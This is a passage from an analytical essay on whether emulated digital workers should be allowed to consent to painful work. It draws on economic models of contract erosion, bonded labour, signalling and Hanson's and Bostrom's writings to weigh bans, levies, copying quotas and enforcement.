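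Basu's examples include the "yellow-dog" contract, in which American workers gave up the right to join a union to get a job. Congress acted against these contracts in 1932. He suggests that if they were legal, jobs that didn't require them might become so much worse that workers who cared strongly about unions would be better off under a ban. He presents this as a possibility that still needs a realistic economic model. The rent calculation is a simple model for digital workers, though it is only as realistic as the assumed premium of 12.

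Basu's argument also changes who counts as the victim. A court reviewing a hazardous job usually asks whether it harmed the worker who took it. In Basu's argument, the victims are other workers who strongly dislike the hazard and now get worse terms for avoiding it. An inspector who interviewed only the workers who accepted the hazard could find them all satisfied and miss those the exception had hurt, some of whom might no longer be running.

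Supporters of an exception might point to an emulated doctor who volunteers to help test a painkiller. Basu discusses a similar argument about torture, in which a terrorist will reveal a bomb's location only if tortured. Even if torture would be justified in that case, he says, it doesn't follow that the law should permit torture in general. The doctor's case is much stronger, but it too only supports letting her volunteer for that test, not letting every firm ask every emulated lawyer to consent to suffering.

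A firm could even exploit the group's size. *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem* (Neeman, 1999) describes how one party can manipulate a large group by offering its members contracts that encourage free-riding. In the game above, a firm could get someone to sign by offering a bonus of 3, although people who sign lose 6 because so many others sign too.

Basu's argument that a limit on hours can sometimes raise wages works less well for digital workers. Low pay makes people work long hours, and long hours keep pay low by increasing the supply of labour, so a limit may move the market to a state with shorter hours and higher pay. But if each digital lawyer worked less, someone could make more copies to supply the missing hours, and labour wouldn't become scarce. A ban on painful work, though, can lower the rent without making labour scarce.

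### Losing other options

An exception might hurt workers who refuse to suffer even before it raised the rent, by making other people less willing to help them. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, by the economist Garance Genicot (2001), describes how this can happen in a poor farming village. The peasants earn nothing for half the year and have no savings or property, so they need to borrow until the harvest. A bank will lend to them only if it expects them to repay, and its only way to enforce repayment is to refuse all future loans to anyone who defaults.

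The village landlord can offer an alternative to a bank loan. He feeds a peasant through the lean season, and the peasant works for him at harvest, when the landlord deducts the debt from his wages. This bonded labour also lets peasants survive after defaulting on a bank loan, because a peasant can keep the whole harvest wage, lose the bank's trust and go to the landlord the next year. The bank foresees this and refuses to lend. The peasants then choose bonded labour freely, in the sense that it is better than going hungry, but they face that choice only because the bank won't lend to them while bonded labour is available.

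In Genicot's numerical example, a peasant earns 2 at harvest and the bank's cost of capital is 11%. A bonded peasant consumes 0.88 in each season. If bonded labour were illegal, the bank would lend the peasant about 0.95 for the lean season, and about 0.95 of the harvest wage would remain after repayment. Every peasant agrees to the bonded contract, even though it leaves them with about 7% less than they would have if such contracts were illegal.

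A ban on bonded labour doesn't always help peasants. If they produce so little that the bank wouldn't lend to them anyway, a ban won't bring them any credit. It may also not help if the landlord can't commit to his terms in advance. He would then offer a peasant who had already defaulted the worst terms she would accept, which would make defaulting unattractive, so the bank could safely lend even without a ban. However, Genicot finds that the landlord may still be able to stop the bank from lending if he can pay borrowers to default. The bank won't lend if it knows he could afford to pay them, so he never actually has to.

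A refuser who is 5 short each period might want a loan to tide her over until business improves. If she could always default and then take a painful job, she would have less reason to protect her credit, so a lender might turn her down, and she would then need the painful job. The comparison with the village is only partial, because painful work would also help her repay, and a lender who can take a share of her wages wherever she works doesn't have to rely on her wish to borrow again. Genicot's mechanism is therefore most likely to matter where courts are weak. If courts are strong, lenders might instead lend only to lawyers who promise to take painful work if they fall behind.

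Workers who refused painful jobs could also lose public benefits. Many governments withhold unemployment benefits from people who turn down suitable work, and once painful work was legal and common, an official might decide that it counted as suitable.

### Accepting pain to look reliable

Most of the erosion argument depends on the assumption that suffering adds 12 to the value of a lawyer's work, and a gain like that is doubtful in most professions. But a lawyer might have a reason to accept pain even if it added no value. *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (Aghion and Hermalin, 1990) shows how people can accept harsh terms simply to prove that they don't expect to need the protection they are giving up.

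The main example is an entrepreneur who knows that her project is likely to succeed but can't prove it to an investor. She can make her confidence believable by promising a large payment if the project fails, even if that means risking her house. The promise is believable because an entrepreneur with a bad project would be more likely to lose the house. But once some people make the promise, an investor takes its absence as a sign of a bad project. An entrepreneur with a good project might prefer that nobody made such promises and that investors treated her as average, but she can't bring that about just by not making the promise herself.

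The same thing could happen to digital lawyers. Suppose 90% are reliable and fail at 5% of their jobs, while the other 10% fail at 20%. A firm would pay 110 per job to a lawyer it knew was reliable and 90 to one it knew was unreliable. If it can't tell them apart, it pays everyone the average, 108. Now suppose the law allows contracts under which a lawyer suffers whenever a job fails.

It might start with a mild penalty that a lawyer would pay 12 to avoid. On average, accepting that penalty is equivalent to losing 0.6 a job for a reliable lawyer and 2.4 for an unreliable one. A reliable lawyer who offers to accept it, and so convinces the firm that she is reliable, gets the equivalent of 109.4, which is better than the 108 she would get otherwise. An unreliable lawyer who did the same would get 107.6, so she has no reason to make the offer, and the firm can believe it.

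But once all the reliable lawyers have signed, the firm concludes that anyone who hasn't is unreliable and offers her 90. Unreliable lawyers now want to sign as well, so the reliable ones have to accept a harsher penalty to stand out. The penalty keeps growing until a lawyer would pay just over 100 to avoid it, at which point an unreliable lawyer would rather take the 90 than sign. Reliable lawyers are left with the equivalent of about 105, whereas both kinds got 108 before the law allowed such contracts.

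The pain doesn't make anyone in this example work harder. A ban would make every lawyer better off without making the firm worse off, though this depends on most lawyers being reliable. If only half were reliable, the average would be 100, and the reliable lawyers would prefer the penalty.

Aghion and Hermalin point out that debtors can't waive many of the laws protecting their homes and wages. Going by their argument, one reason may be that if people could waive a protection, some would do so as a signal, and others would then feel pressure to do the same. They think laws requiring benefits such as maternity leave may help for similar reasons. A digital worker who asked for a painless contract might likewise seem to be expecting trouble.

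Signalling would probably matter less for copies than for human applicants, because a firm can hire a copy of a lawyer whose record it already knows, or test one copy before renting a thousand. It is more likely among new minds, or among copies that have had very different experiences since they split. In those cases, it could spread consent to pain to occupations where pain is useless.

### The 48-hour week in Britain

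Europe's legal limit on working hours provides a partial human test of whether exceptions of this kind spread. The law limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, but lets countries allow individual workers to opt out, as the United Kingdom did when it introduced the limit in 1998. On paper, workers lose this protection only if they freely give it up. They must agree in writing and can later change their minds with at most three months' notice, and employers may not dismiss or penalise them for refusing.

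Surveys in the early 2000s suggested that about a third of British workers had signed an opt-out from the 48-hour limit on the working week. The legal researchers Catherine Barnard, Simon Deakin and Richard Hobbs studied the opt-out at around that time and found it in wide use. But if competition always eroded such protections, nearly everyone would have signed. Only about a sixth of workers were working more than 48 hours a week, so many people seem to have given up the protection without needing to.

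In a 2003 review, the European Commission noted that British employers commonly asked new recruits to sign the opt-out along with their employment contract. It doubted that these recruits were really free to refuse. A rule against penalising refusal does little for job applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. The following year, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about German ambulance workers that each worker must consent individually, expressly and freely. British workers can still sign the opt-out, even though Britain has left the European Union.

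So signing became routine for many people who didn't particularly want to work long hours, as critics of a consent exception would predict. But most workers didn't sign, and they went on working. This counts against any general claim that an exception soon makes its rule ineffective.

The comparison with the British opt-out is weakest on displacement, the main worry about digital workers, and stronger on how consent becomes a standard form. A British employee who likes working 60 hours can't make a thousand copies of herself to take her colleagues' jobs. Many British employers also have no use for a 60-hour week, so they gain little from the opt-out except less paperwork. And a law against dismissing people who refuse wouldn't protect a digital worker who refused and then lost her machine to a higher bidder, because nobody would have dismissed her.

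### Higher pay for unpleasant work

Adam Smith gave a reason to think that workers who accept pain would keep some of the gain. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that disagreeable jobs have to pay more than otherwise similar pleasant ones, or nobody would do them. He noted that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, because the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. Economists call this extra pay a compensating difference.

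Mill thought Smith was wrong about the worst jobs. He said the most exhausting and repulsive work was almost always the worst paid, because the people who did it had no choice. Smith's argument works best for workers who could get a more pleasant job instead, and a digital worker near subsistence may not have that option.

Copying weakens compensating differences, the extra pay that workers get for unpleasant jobs, even for workers who have a choice. Suppose five lawyers would want at least 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in extra pay to do a painful job. If firms have three such jobs to fill and pay everyone the same, they have to offer 9, which is 8 more than the most willing lawyer requires. If they can hire copies of that lawyer, they need to offer only 1, however many jobs there are. The extra pay then compensates the person who minds the work least, and doesn't measure how bad it would be for anyone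 else.

Still, even the most willing lawyer might want a lot. If she wouldn't accept severe pain for less than 20 extra, and the pain adds only 12 to the value of her work, no firm will pay for it. An exception would then have no effect as long as lawyers could afford to hold out for 20. This is most likely for extreme suffering and least likely for mild, constant anxiety, which some people hardly mind and which a firm could ask for in many jobs.

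### When refusers could keep their machines

Refusers can survive alongside accepters if there is enough work in which suffering gives no advantage. Suppose painful jobs paying 112 can use only 400,000 of the million machines, and everyone who does the remaining work earns 100. Owners of the other 600,000 machines can't charge more than 100 in rent, because no one working on them earns more. Accepters have no advantage there, so refusers can afford the rent. This might hold even if painful jobs took up 90% of the machines.

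The rent rises to 112 only if painful work could profitably use nearly all the hardware. If contract law is the only trade in which pain helps, and it uses a small part of the world's machines, accepters will take over contract law and refusers will have to learn another trade. Refusers lose something, since retraining costs money and they may have loved the law, but they can keep running. Accepters might still gain on them slowly, because a worker who can take painful or painless jobs is less likely to be idle.

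A consent exception could be safe while it covers a few tasks, such as painkiller trials, and become dangerous as it covers more. Each extension might look minor. Someone who has agreed that a volunteer may undergo severe pain for medical research could find it hard to explain why another volunteer may not feel mildly anxious while checking invoices. But invoice checking might involve hundreds of millions of copies, compared with perhaps a thousand volunteers in pain trials.

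Customers could also keep painless work profitable by paying about 12% more for it, whether machines were scarce or plentiful, because an accepter produces that much more. Even if only the customers who used 30% of the machines insisted on painless work and paid the extra, 300,000 of the million machines could run workers who weren't suffering.

Those workers wouldn't necessarily be refusers, because an accepter can do painless work too. The extra payment protects workers from pain on those jobs, whether or not they would accept it. Customers would also need a way to check, and might have to pay for it. If checking cost 3 a period, the price would have to be 15% higher. Buyers of legal contracts probably wouldn't pay that, but buyers of a digital companion might.

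A worker who refuses pain can also cover the rent by being more skilled, but only until an equally skilled worker is willing to accept pain. Outside income is more dependable than skill, provided it is at least 12 per period when the rent is 112.

Even a refuser who owns her machine may be unable to replace it. Suppose a machine lasts 20 periods, and power and upkeep cost 20 a period. The refuser earns 100 a period and saves 80, so she has 1,600 when the machine wears out. If factories can only replace old machines and not add to the total, buyers will bid for each new one according to what an accepter could earn with it. An accepter earns 112 a period and keeps 92 after costs, which comes to 1,840 over the machine's life, ignoring interest. The refuser has covered her costs in every period, but she is 240 short of the price of a new machine.

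## Rules that might stop the erosion

A government that wanted to keep refusers in business could try to stop accepters from coming into existence, or change how much accepting pays. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worried about a broader version of this problem, in which competition favours minds that only work, or that aren't even conscious, over "eudaemonic" minds that still care about things like friendship, art and play. He thought trying to prevent the competitors from arising was hopeless. Error-checking could stop random changes during copying, but some people alive today would already give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and others might change their values with experience.

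Accepters are just as hard to prevent, since some people already take painful jobs without minding much. A rule has a better chance of working if it allows accepters to exist but changes what they earn. Bostrom adds that such rules needn't favour eudaemonic minds in every line of work, as long as they preserve some work for those minds. Refusers likewise need only enough affordable machines to run on.

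### A ban with no exceptions

If nobody may sell painful work, accepters earn 100 like everyone else. Machine owners or customers lose the extra 12, and the emulated doctor can't volunteer for the painkiller trial. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about computer characters in entertainment, suggest that exceptions may be harder to justify for digital minds than for humans, because it may be easier to make digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. That reasoning doesn't cover research that requires real pain, but it may well apply to checking invoices. A ban also gives firms more reason to look for painless methods.

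Employers can most easily get around the ban on severe suffering by keeping workers' suffering just below the legal threshold. If severe anxiety raises a lawyer's output by 12% and the worst legal anxiety raises it by 9%, workers who accept the legal kind still go from 1% of the population to 99% in 107 rounds, compared with 82 for workers who accept severe anxiety. Lowering the threshold would reduce this advantage, but inspectors would then have to tell whether a lawyer was suffering or just being careful.

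### Suffering without pay

A narrower exception would let people suffer by choice as long as nobody paid them for it. Most countries have roughly this rule for kidneys, which people may donate but not sell. An accepter who volunteered for one period in a hundred would earn an average of 99 per period, compared with a refuser's 100, so selection would slightly favour refusers.

However, when workers live at subsistence, paying them a wage is hard to distinguish from giving them a free machine to run on. Suppose an investor pays to run a million volunteers, gives them no wages, and sells the contracts they draft. The volunteers are about as well off as paid workers who spend everything on rent, and the investor keeps the extra 12. The rule would therefore have to stop anyone, including the firm, from profiting from the suffering. A public hospital could then run a painkiller trial with volunteers,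 but a law firm couldn't use them to check contracts.

The hospital would still have to pay for the machines during the trial, and a refuser who was 5 short of its running costs might volunteer just to keep running. The hospital could avoid this by taking only volunteers who already had a machine to go back to. Firms might also reward volunteers later, for example by hiring them first for painless jobs, which would be hard to prove.

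### An income that doesn't depend on accepting

An adequate income makes a worker's consent much more likely to be voluntary. But an equal cash payment to every worker leaves those who accept suffering (accepters) just as far ahead of those who refuse, and the money can end up with the machine owners. Suppose there are a million machines and accepters have bid the rent on each up to 112 a period. If the government pays every worker 12 a period, accepters can bid the rent up by another 12, and the owners collect the 12 million a period that the government pays out.

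The government could provide machines instead. If it leased 300,000 of them at 112 and rented them to existing workers at 100, the scheme would cost 3.6 million per period. Places in the scheme would have to be non-transferable, or holders who needed money could sell them to accepters.

New copies would also have to be excluded from any guaranteed minimum income. Bostrom expects such a scheme to go bankrupt very quickly if emulations can copy themselves without limit. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light, he points out, would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while its population could grow exponentially. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if everyone received the same payment, it would fall below what a biological human needs to live. They add that if the government instead tried to give everyone the same benefit, most of the money would go to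 digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

Reserving machines for refusers wouldn't remove the accepters' advantage on the other 700,000. Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive while its share of the population shrinks. Reserved machines protect refusers from dying out. In his own scenario, Bostrom would still call the shrinking share a disaster, because so many resources would go to lives without much value. For a ban on suffering, it matters a great deal whether the growing population outside the scheme is in pain.

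### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on digital reproduction by asking what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily. They expect that governments would restrict births if people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be fair to apply similar ones to digital minds.

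Bostrom and Shulman add that firms and states may create minds without the sympathy a parent has for a child. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough because of how others would treat them or how their makers built them.

A bond would let a new copy turn down painful work, but it would also affect which copies people made. With rent at 112, a refuser falls 12 short each period, so supporting her for 100 periods would take a bond of 1,200. A lender who put up the bond could lose all of it on a refuser and nothing on an accepter, so he would have even more reason to finance accepters.

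A quota works better if each original person gets the same number of copies and can't sell the right to make them. Then if 1% of the originals are accepters, accepters stay at 1% of the population. But the quota would also have to limit computing power, because one lawyer running a thousand times faster could do the work of a thousand copies.

Equal quotas would also stop a brilliant surgeon from making more copies than a mediocre one, so patients could lose a lot. If the quotas made workers scarce, pay would rise well above running costs, which would help refusers but create the problem that worries Hanson most.

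### A levy on the extra earnings

A levy would keep painful work legal but remove the extra pay. In the example, an accepter who earns 112 would pay 12 and keep 100, the same as a refuser. Neither could then afford more copies than the other, and someone who loved the painful job could still do it. Bostrom prefers this approach for his own problem. He thinks a ban would be crude and costly, and would rather tax the efficient but joyless way of working and subsidise the alternative, so that people use the joyless way only where it brings the greatest returns.

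The regulator would have to know how much more workers earn by accepting pain. At a levy of 11, accepters would keep an advantage of 1 and could still take over, though it would take 924 rounds. At 13, their share would shrink. Guessing high is therefore safer, although a levy far too high would effectively be a ban. The extra earnings also vary between jobs. If a painkiller trial paid an extra 40, a levy of 12 would leave its subjects with 28 to spend on copies, which would matter little if such trials were rare. The regulator would need a separate figure for at least each large trade.

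Employers could reply that a lawyer earns 112 because she is good at law. To check, the regulator could start two copies of her from the same saved state, give them the same contract, and let only one suffer. But this test causes the suffering that the levy is supposed to discourage, and a copy who knows the test's purpose can deliberately underperform. Employers might also reward accepters in ways that don't look like earnings, such as faster machines.

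A government that kept the levy would profit from the suffering. With 400,000 painful jobs, it would collect 4.8 million a period, which might make officials reluctant to restrict such jobs. It could instead pay the money to workers in painless jobs, which would allow a lower levy. If a tenth of workers did painful jobs, a levy of 10.8 would fund a subsidy of 1.2 for the others, and everyone would end up with 101.2. If half did, a levy of 6 would fund a subsidy of 6.

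In 1994, Hanson preferred a tax to a ban. The tax would fall on all emulations and their copies, and the proceeds would go to people who would otherwise lose from the new economy. He expected the tax to slow the growth of wealth, though wealth would still grow faster than in a world without emulations. He also admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. The tax wouldn't help refusers catch up, because they would pay the same amount per copy as accepters.

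### Hanson's case against wage floors

Hanson later objected to rules that keep digital workers' pay well above what they cost to run. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he starts from the economist Paul Krugman's 2006 account of Russian serfdom. Like Fenoaltea, Krugman thought that nobody gains by enslaving workers whose free wage would barely cover their keep. By 1300, wages in crowded Europe were so low that serfdom had withered away. In the 16th century, gunpowder made the nomads of the steppe less dangerous, and Russians could settle rich new land. Workers became scarce, and competition among landowners would have driven up wages, so the ruling class tied the peasants to the land.

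Suppose an emulation costs $10 a year to run, but a minimum wage or a limit on copying keeps the market wage at $100. Anyone who can run a copy in secret gains $90 a year from its work. Hanson expects this would tempt many people, and that criminals might copy ordinary emulations against their will, run the copies on hidden computers, and torture them into working. To catch them, inspectors might have to keep checking every physical object that could contain a computer. He thinks letting wages fall to near subsistence would be far more robust, because there would be much less to gain from enslaving anyone.

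If he is right, a rule that spares one group of workers mild suffering could cause much worse suffering for another. Suppose a wage floor spares a million workers an anxious job but leads criminals to enslave 10,000 hidden copies. If a year as a hidden slave is more than a hundred times as bad as a year in the anxious job, the wage floor does more harm than good.

Historians have tested the economic part of this argument. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that plentiful land and scarce labour caused serfdom. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie examined 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker did lead to more coercion. A summary of the paper describes the net effect as neither huge nor trivial. The effect was weaker where labour was extremely scarce, because landlords faced practical limits on how much they could coerce the workers they had.

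The Black Death is harder to explain. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts Robert Brenner's objection to Domar that the plague killed a similar share of people in western and eastern Europe, yet coercion declined in the west while serfdom intensified in the east. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain how both could happen. When workers are scarce, their output sells for more, which makes coercing them more profitable. But scarcity can also give workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to coerce. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger, as it may have been in eastern Europe, where towns offered serfs little escape.

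Unlike a peasant who could flee to a town, an emulation copied onto a secret computer has nowhere to escape to. Higher wages elsewhere make her work more valuable to her owner without giving her a better alternative, so Hanson's argument is stronger for hidden emulations than for peasants.

His remedy of letting pay fall to subsistence is less convincing, because it would bring back the erosion that the rules are supposed to prevent. It would also do little about sadists, who want the suffering rather than the worker's wages. Caplan (2016) thinks treating emulations well would become more expensive as their economy grew. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson describes Caplan as believing that high wages today depend on a limited supply of substitutes for human workers, and that a much larger supply would lead to slavery unless people had strong moral objections. The two therefore disagree about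 whether falling wages would make slavery less tempting or more likely.

### Which rules would create hidden slaves

Hanson's objection applies most strongly to copying limits that make labour scarce, and much less to reserved machines, which help refusers pay the rent without raising the market wage.

The tax Hanson recommended in 1994 would also create an incentive to cheat. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the government charges $90 for each registered copy, an honest employer has to earn $100 from each worker to break even. A criminal who runs an unregistered copy gains $90. A small tax would create less temptation. Hanson did warn against especially heavy taxes, but because he thought they might provoke emulations to revolt.

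A levy on painful work creates a much smaller temptation. Suppose painless work earns 100 and a machine costs 100. An employer who hides a painful job gains at most the levy of 12 he would have paid, or 12% of running costs, compared with 900% in Hanson's example. Raising the levy to 20 or banning the work doesn't increase the temptation, because he could choose painless work and break even. If a hidden machine costs 15 a period more than a legal one, perhaps because its owner has to disguise its heat, hiding the work isn't worth it.

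A total ban is probably easier to enforce than a levy, because an inspector who finds a worker in severe pain has found a crime and doesn't need to check whether the employer paid the right amount.

### Looking for hidden workers

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers. They compare this to protecting children from abuse at home. To preserve privacy, a digital mind with full access to the computer could inspect it, report any crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so everyone could check how it worked. They also warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

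Such an inspector can search only computers that the government knows about, and Hanson's objection concerns the others. Regulators could register machines at the factory, which might work while only a few companies can make suitable chips. Registration would become harder if hardware shrank as much as Hanson imagined in 1994. He estimated that a mechanical computer built at the scale of molecules could fit in a body 7 millimetres tall and run a mind about 260 times as fast as a human brain, using about 16 watts. Nobody can build such a computer, but if somebody could, Hanson's worry about every object would hardly be an exaggeration.

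Governments could also penalize customers, since a hidden lawyer's contracts earn money only if somebody buys them. The law could require each contract to carry proof of which registered machine produced it, and hold buyers liable if they didn't check. The United States already bars imports made with forced labour. If a buyer saved $90 by using a slave's work and had a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $900 would make the purchase unprofitable on average.

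A criminal might evade this by having a registered lawyer sign contracts that nine hidden copies drafted. Tax officials could catch the criminal if they noticed sales of ten times what one machine can produce. Customer liability wouldn't affect an owner who used the work himself, for example by having the slaves trade shares for him.

A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* noted that if free and enslaved labour cost almost the same, slavery would disappear even if buyers only slightly preferred free labour. This supports Hanson's case for low wages. It also means modest inspections and penalties might be enough to enforce a ban or a levy on painful work, while a wage floor ten times the running cost would need much stricter enforcement.

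### Countries that allow painful work

A country that bans painful work might lose business to one that allows it. Bostrom argues that when a country gives up productivity to protect what it values, rivals that don't can grow faster and eventually leave it marginal or extinct. So even if a ban stopped selection among a country's workers, selection among countries would favor those without a ban. With emulations this could happen quickly, and governments that expected it might drop their protections before losing anything.

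Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement. A singleton has no outside competitors to overtake it while it spends resources on protections. Bostrom argues that if unregulated competition would eliminate what we value, a local policy couldn't stop it for long, but he doesn't claim to know that it would.

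The need for such a power is more urgent the more painful work adds to the whole economy. Imagine two countries of equal size that spend everything they earn on expansion, where only one uses painful work. If painful work raises that country's entire output by 12%, its share of their combined output grows from half to 90% in 20 rounds. If the 12% gain applies to only 2% of what it produces, its overall advantage is 0.24% a round, and the same change takes 917 rounds. The other country might well accept that disadvantage for a long time, or have other advantages that outweigh it.

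A country could also apply the levy to imports to protect its home market. If foreign lawyers who accept pain can sell a contract for 89 instead of 100, a 12% charge brings the price back to about 100. This wouldn't help the country's own lawyers sell abroad, but foreign firms would no longer gain by using painful work to serve customers there. If several large countries did the same, they might remove most of the advantage without a world government.

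Bostrom and Shulman prefer joint action for a similar reason. They don't want the most ethical countries or companies to fall behind everyone else by adopting overly burdensome rules. They suggest that countries might one day enforce agreements with "treaty bots", AI systems that both sides build or inspect. The bots would be useful only if neither side could secretly insert a weakness. A tyrannical government could also use the same technology to enforce its rule with exact copies of loyal minds.

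Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make it more likely that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. This risk is especially serious for digital workers. A worker in one bad country might persuade somebody abroad to run her, but under a global power, nobody outside its control could do so. A global regulator with access to every computer could find dissidents as well as tortured copies. If it mistakenly decided that some kind of mind couldn't suffer, there would be no other country whose experience might prove it wrong. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be quite minimal and let people experiment, since it could always intervene later, but the power to intervene would also give it the means to expand its role.

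A treaty limited to severe suffering and large data centres would miss some hidden workers, but it would give an oppressive government less power to misuse. If the advantage from pain is closer to 0.24% than to 12%, this narrower treaty is a much better choice than a broader one.

### An exit from an unbearable life

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" that would let a digital worker die if its life became permanently worse than not existing. He also thinks it would be very valuable to ensure that somebody could step in if the whole economy became dystopian.

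An exit would at least limit how long a worker could suffer, but workers who accept suffering would still have an advantage. An employer could replace each worker who left with a new copy from the same saved state, and that copy would suffer until it left too. Over time, the employer would also do better by copying workers who were slow to leave. The law could prevent some of this by banning the reuse, at least for that job, of any saved state whose copies chose to leave. The employer would then lose his investment in that worker's training, which would give him a reason to stop the pain before any worker wants to die.

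Death is also a harsh alternative for a worker who only wants a better job. The law could let her stop the painful task immediately and wait in storage, with a guarantee that someone would offer to restart her on decent terms. She could still choose deletion, perhaps after a comfortable day to reconsider, since a person in agony may not be able to judge whether the rest of her life would be worth living. These rules would not help the hidden worker, because an owner who breaks the law to run her is unlikely to give her a way out.

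### Work that some minds want

Libertarians can object that these rules take away choices people want. For example, some lawyers may find painful cases so absorbing that an easier career would bore them. *The Future of Slavery* points out that free people have often sold employers considerable control over their work for short periods, and that the arrangement becomes more like slavery the harder it is to change jobs. It also notes that in hard times people have sold themselves or their children into slavery, on the grounds that it is "better to be fed than dead". A government that banned those sales without providing food could have made the families worse off.

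If adults are entitled to choose painful work, a total ban wrongs a lawyer who loves such work and can easily leave it. She has much less to complain about under the levy, because she keeps the job and gives up only the extra 12, which competition would eventually have passed to machine owners or customers anyway. Under the rule against profiting, she could volunteer for research but not practise her chosen kind of law.

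The objection about existence is harder to answer. A lawyer may want a thousand copies that can pay their way only through painful work, and the copies might be glad to exist. If factories can keep adding machines, cheaper contracts would probably attract more customers, so a ban would mean fewer lawyers. Anyone who thinks that extra lives worth living make the world better should count this as a loss, provided these lives are worth living. But if nobody can add machines, a ban would only replace a million accepters with a million refusers, whose copies have just as good a claim to exist.
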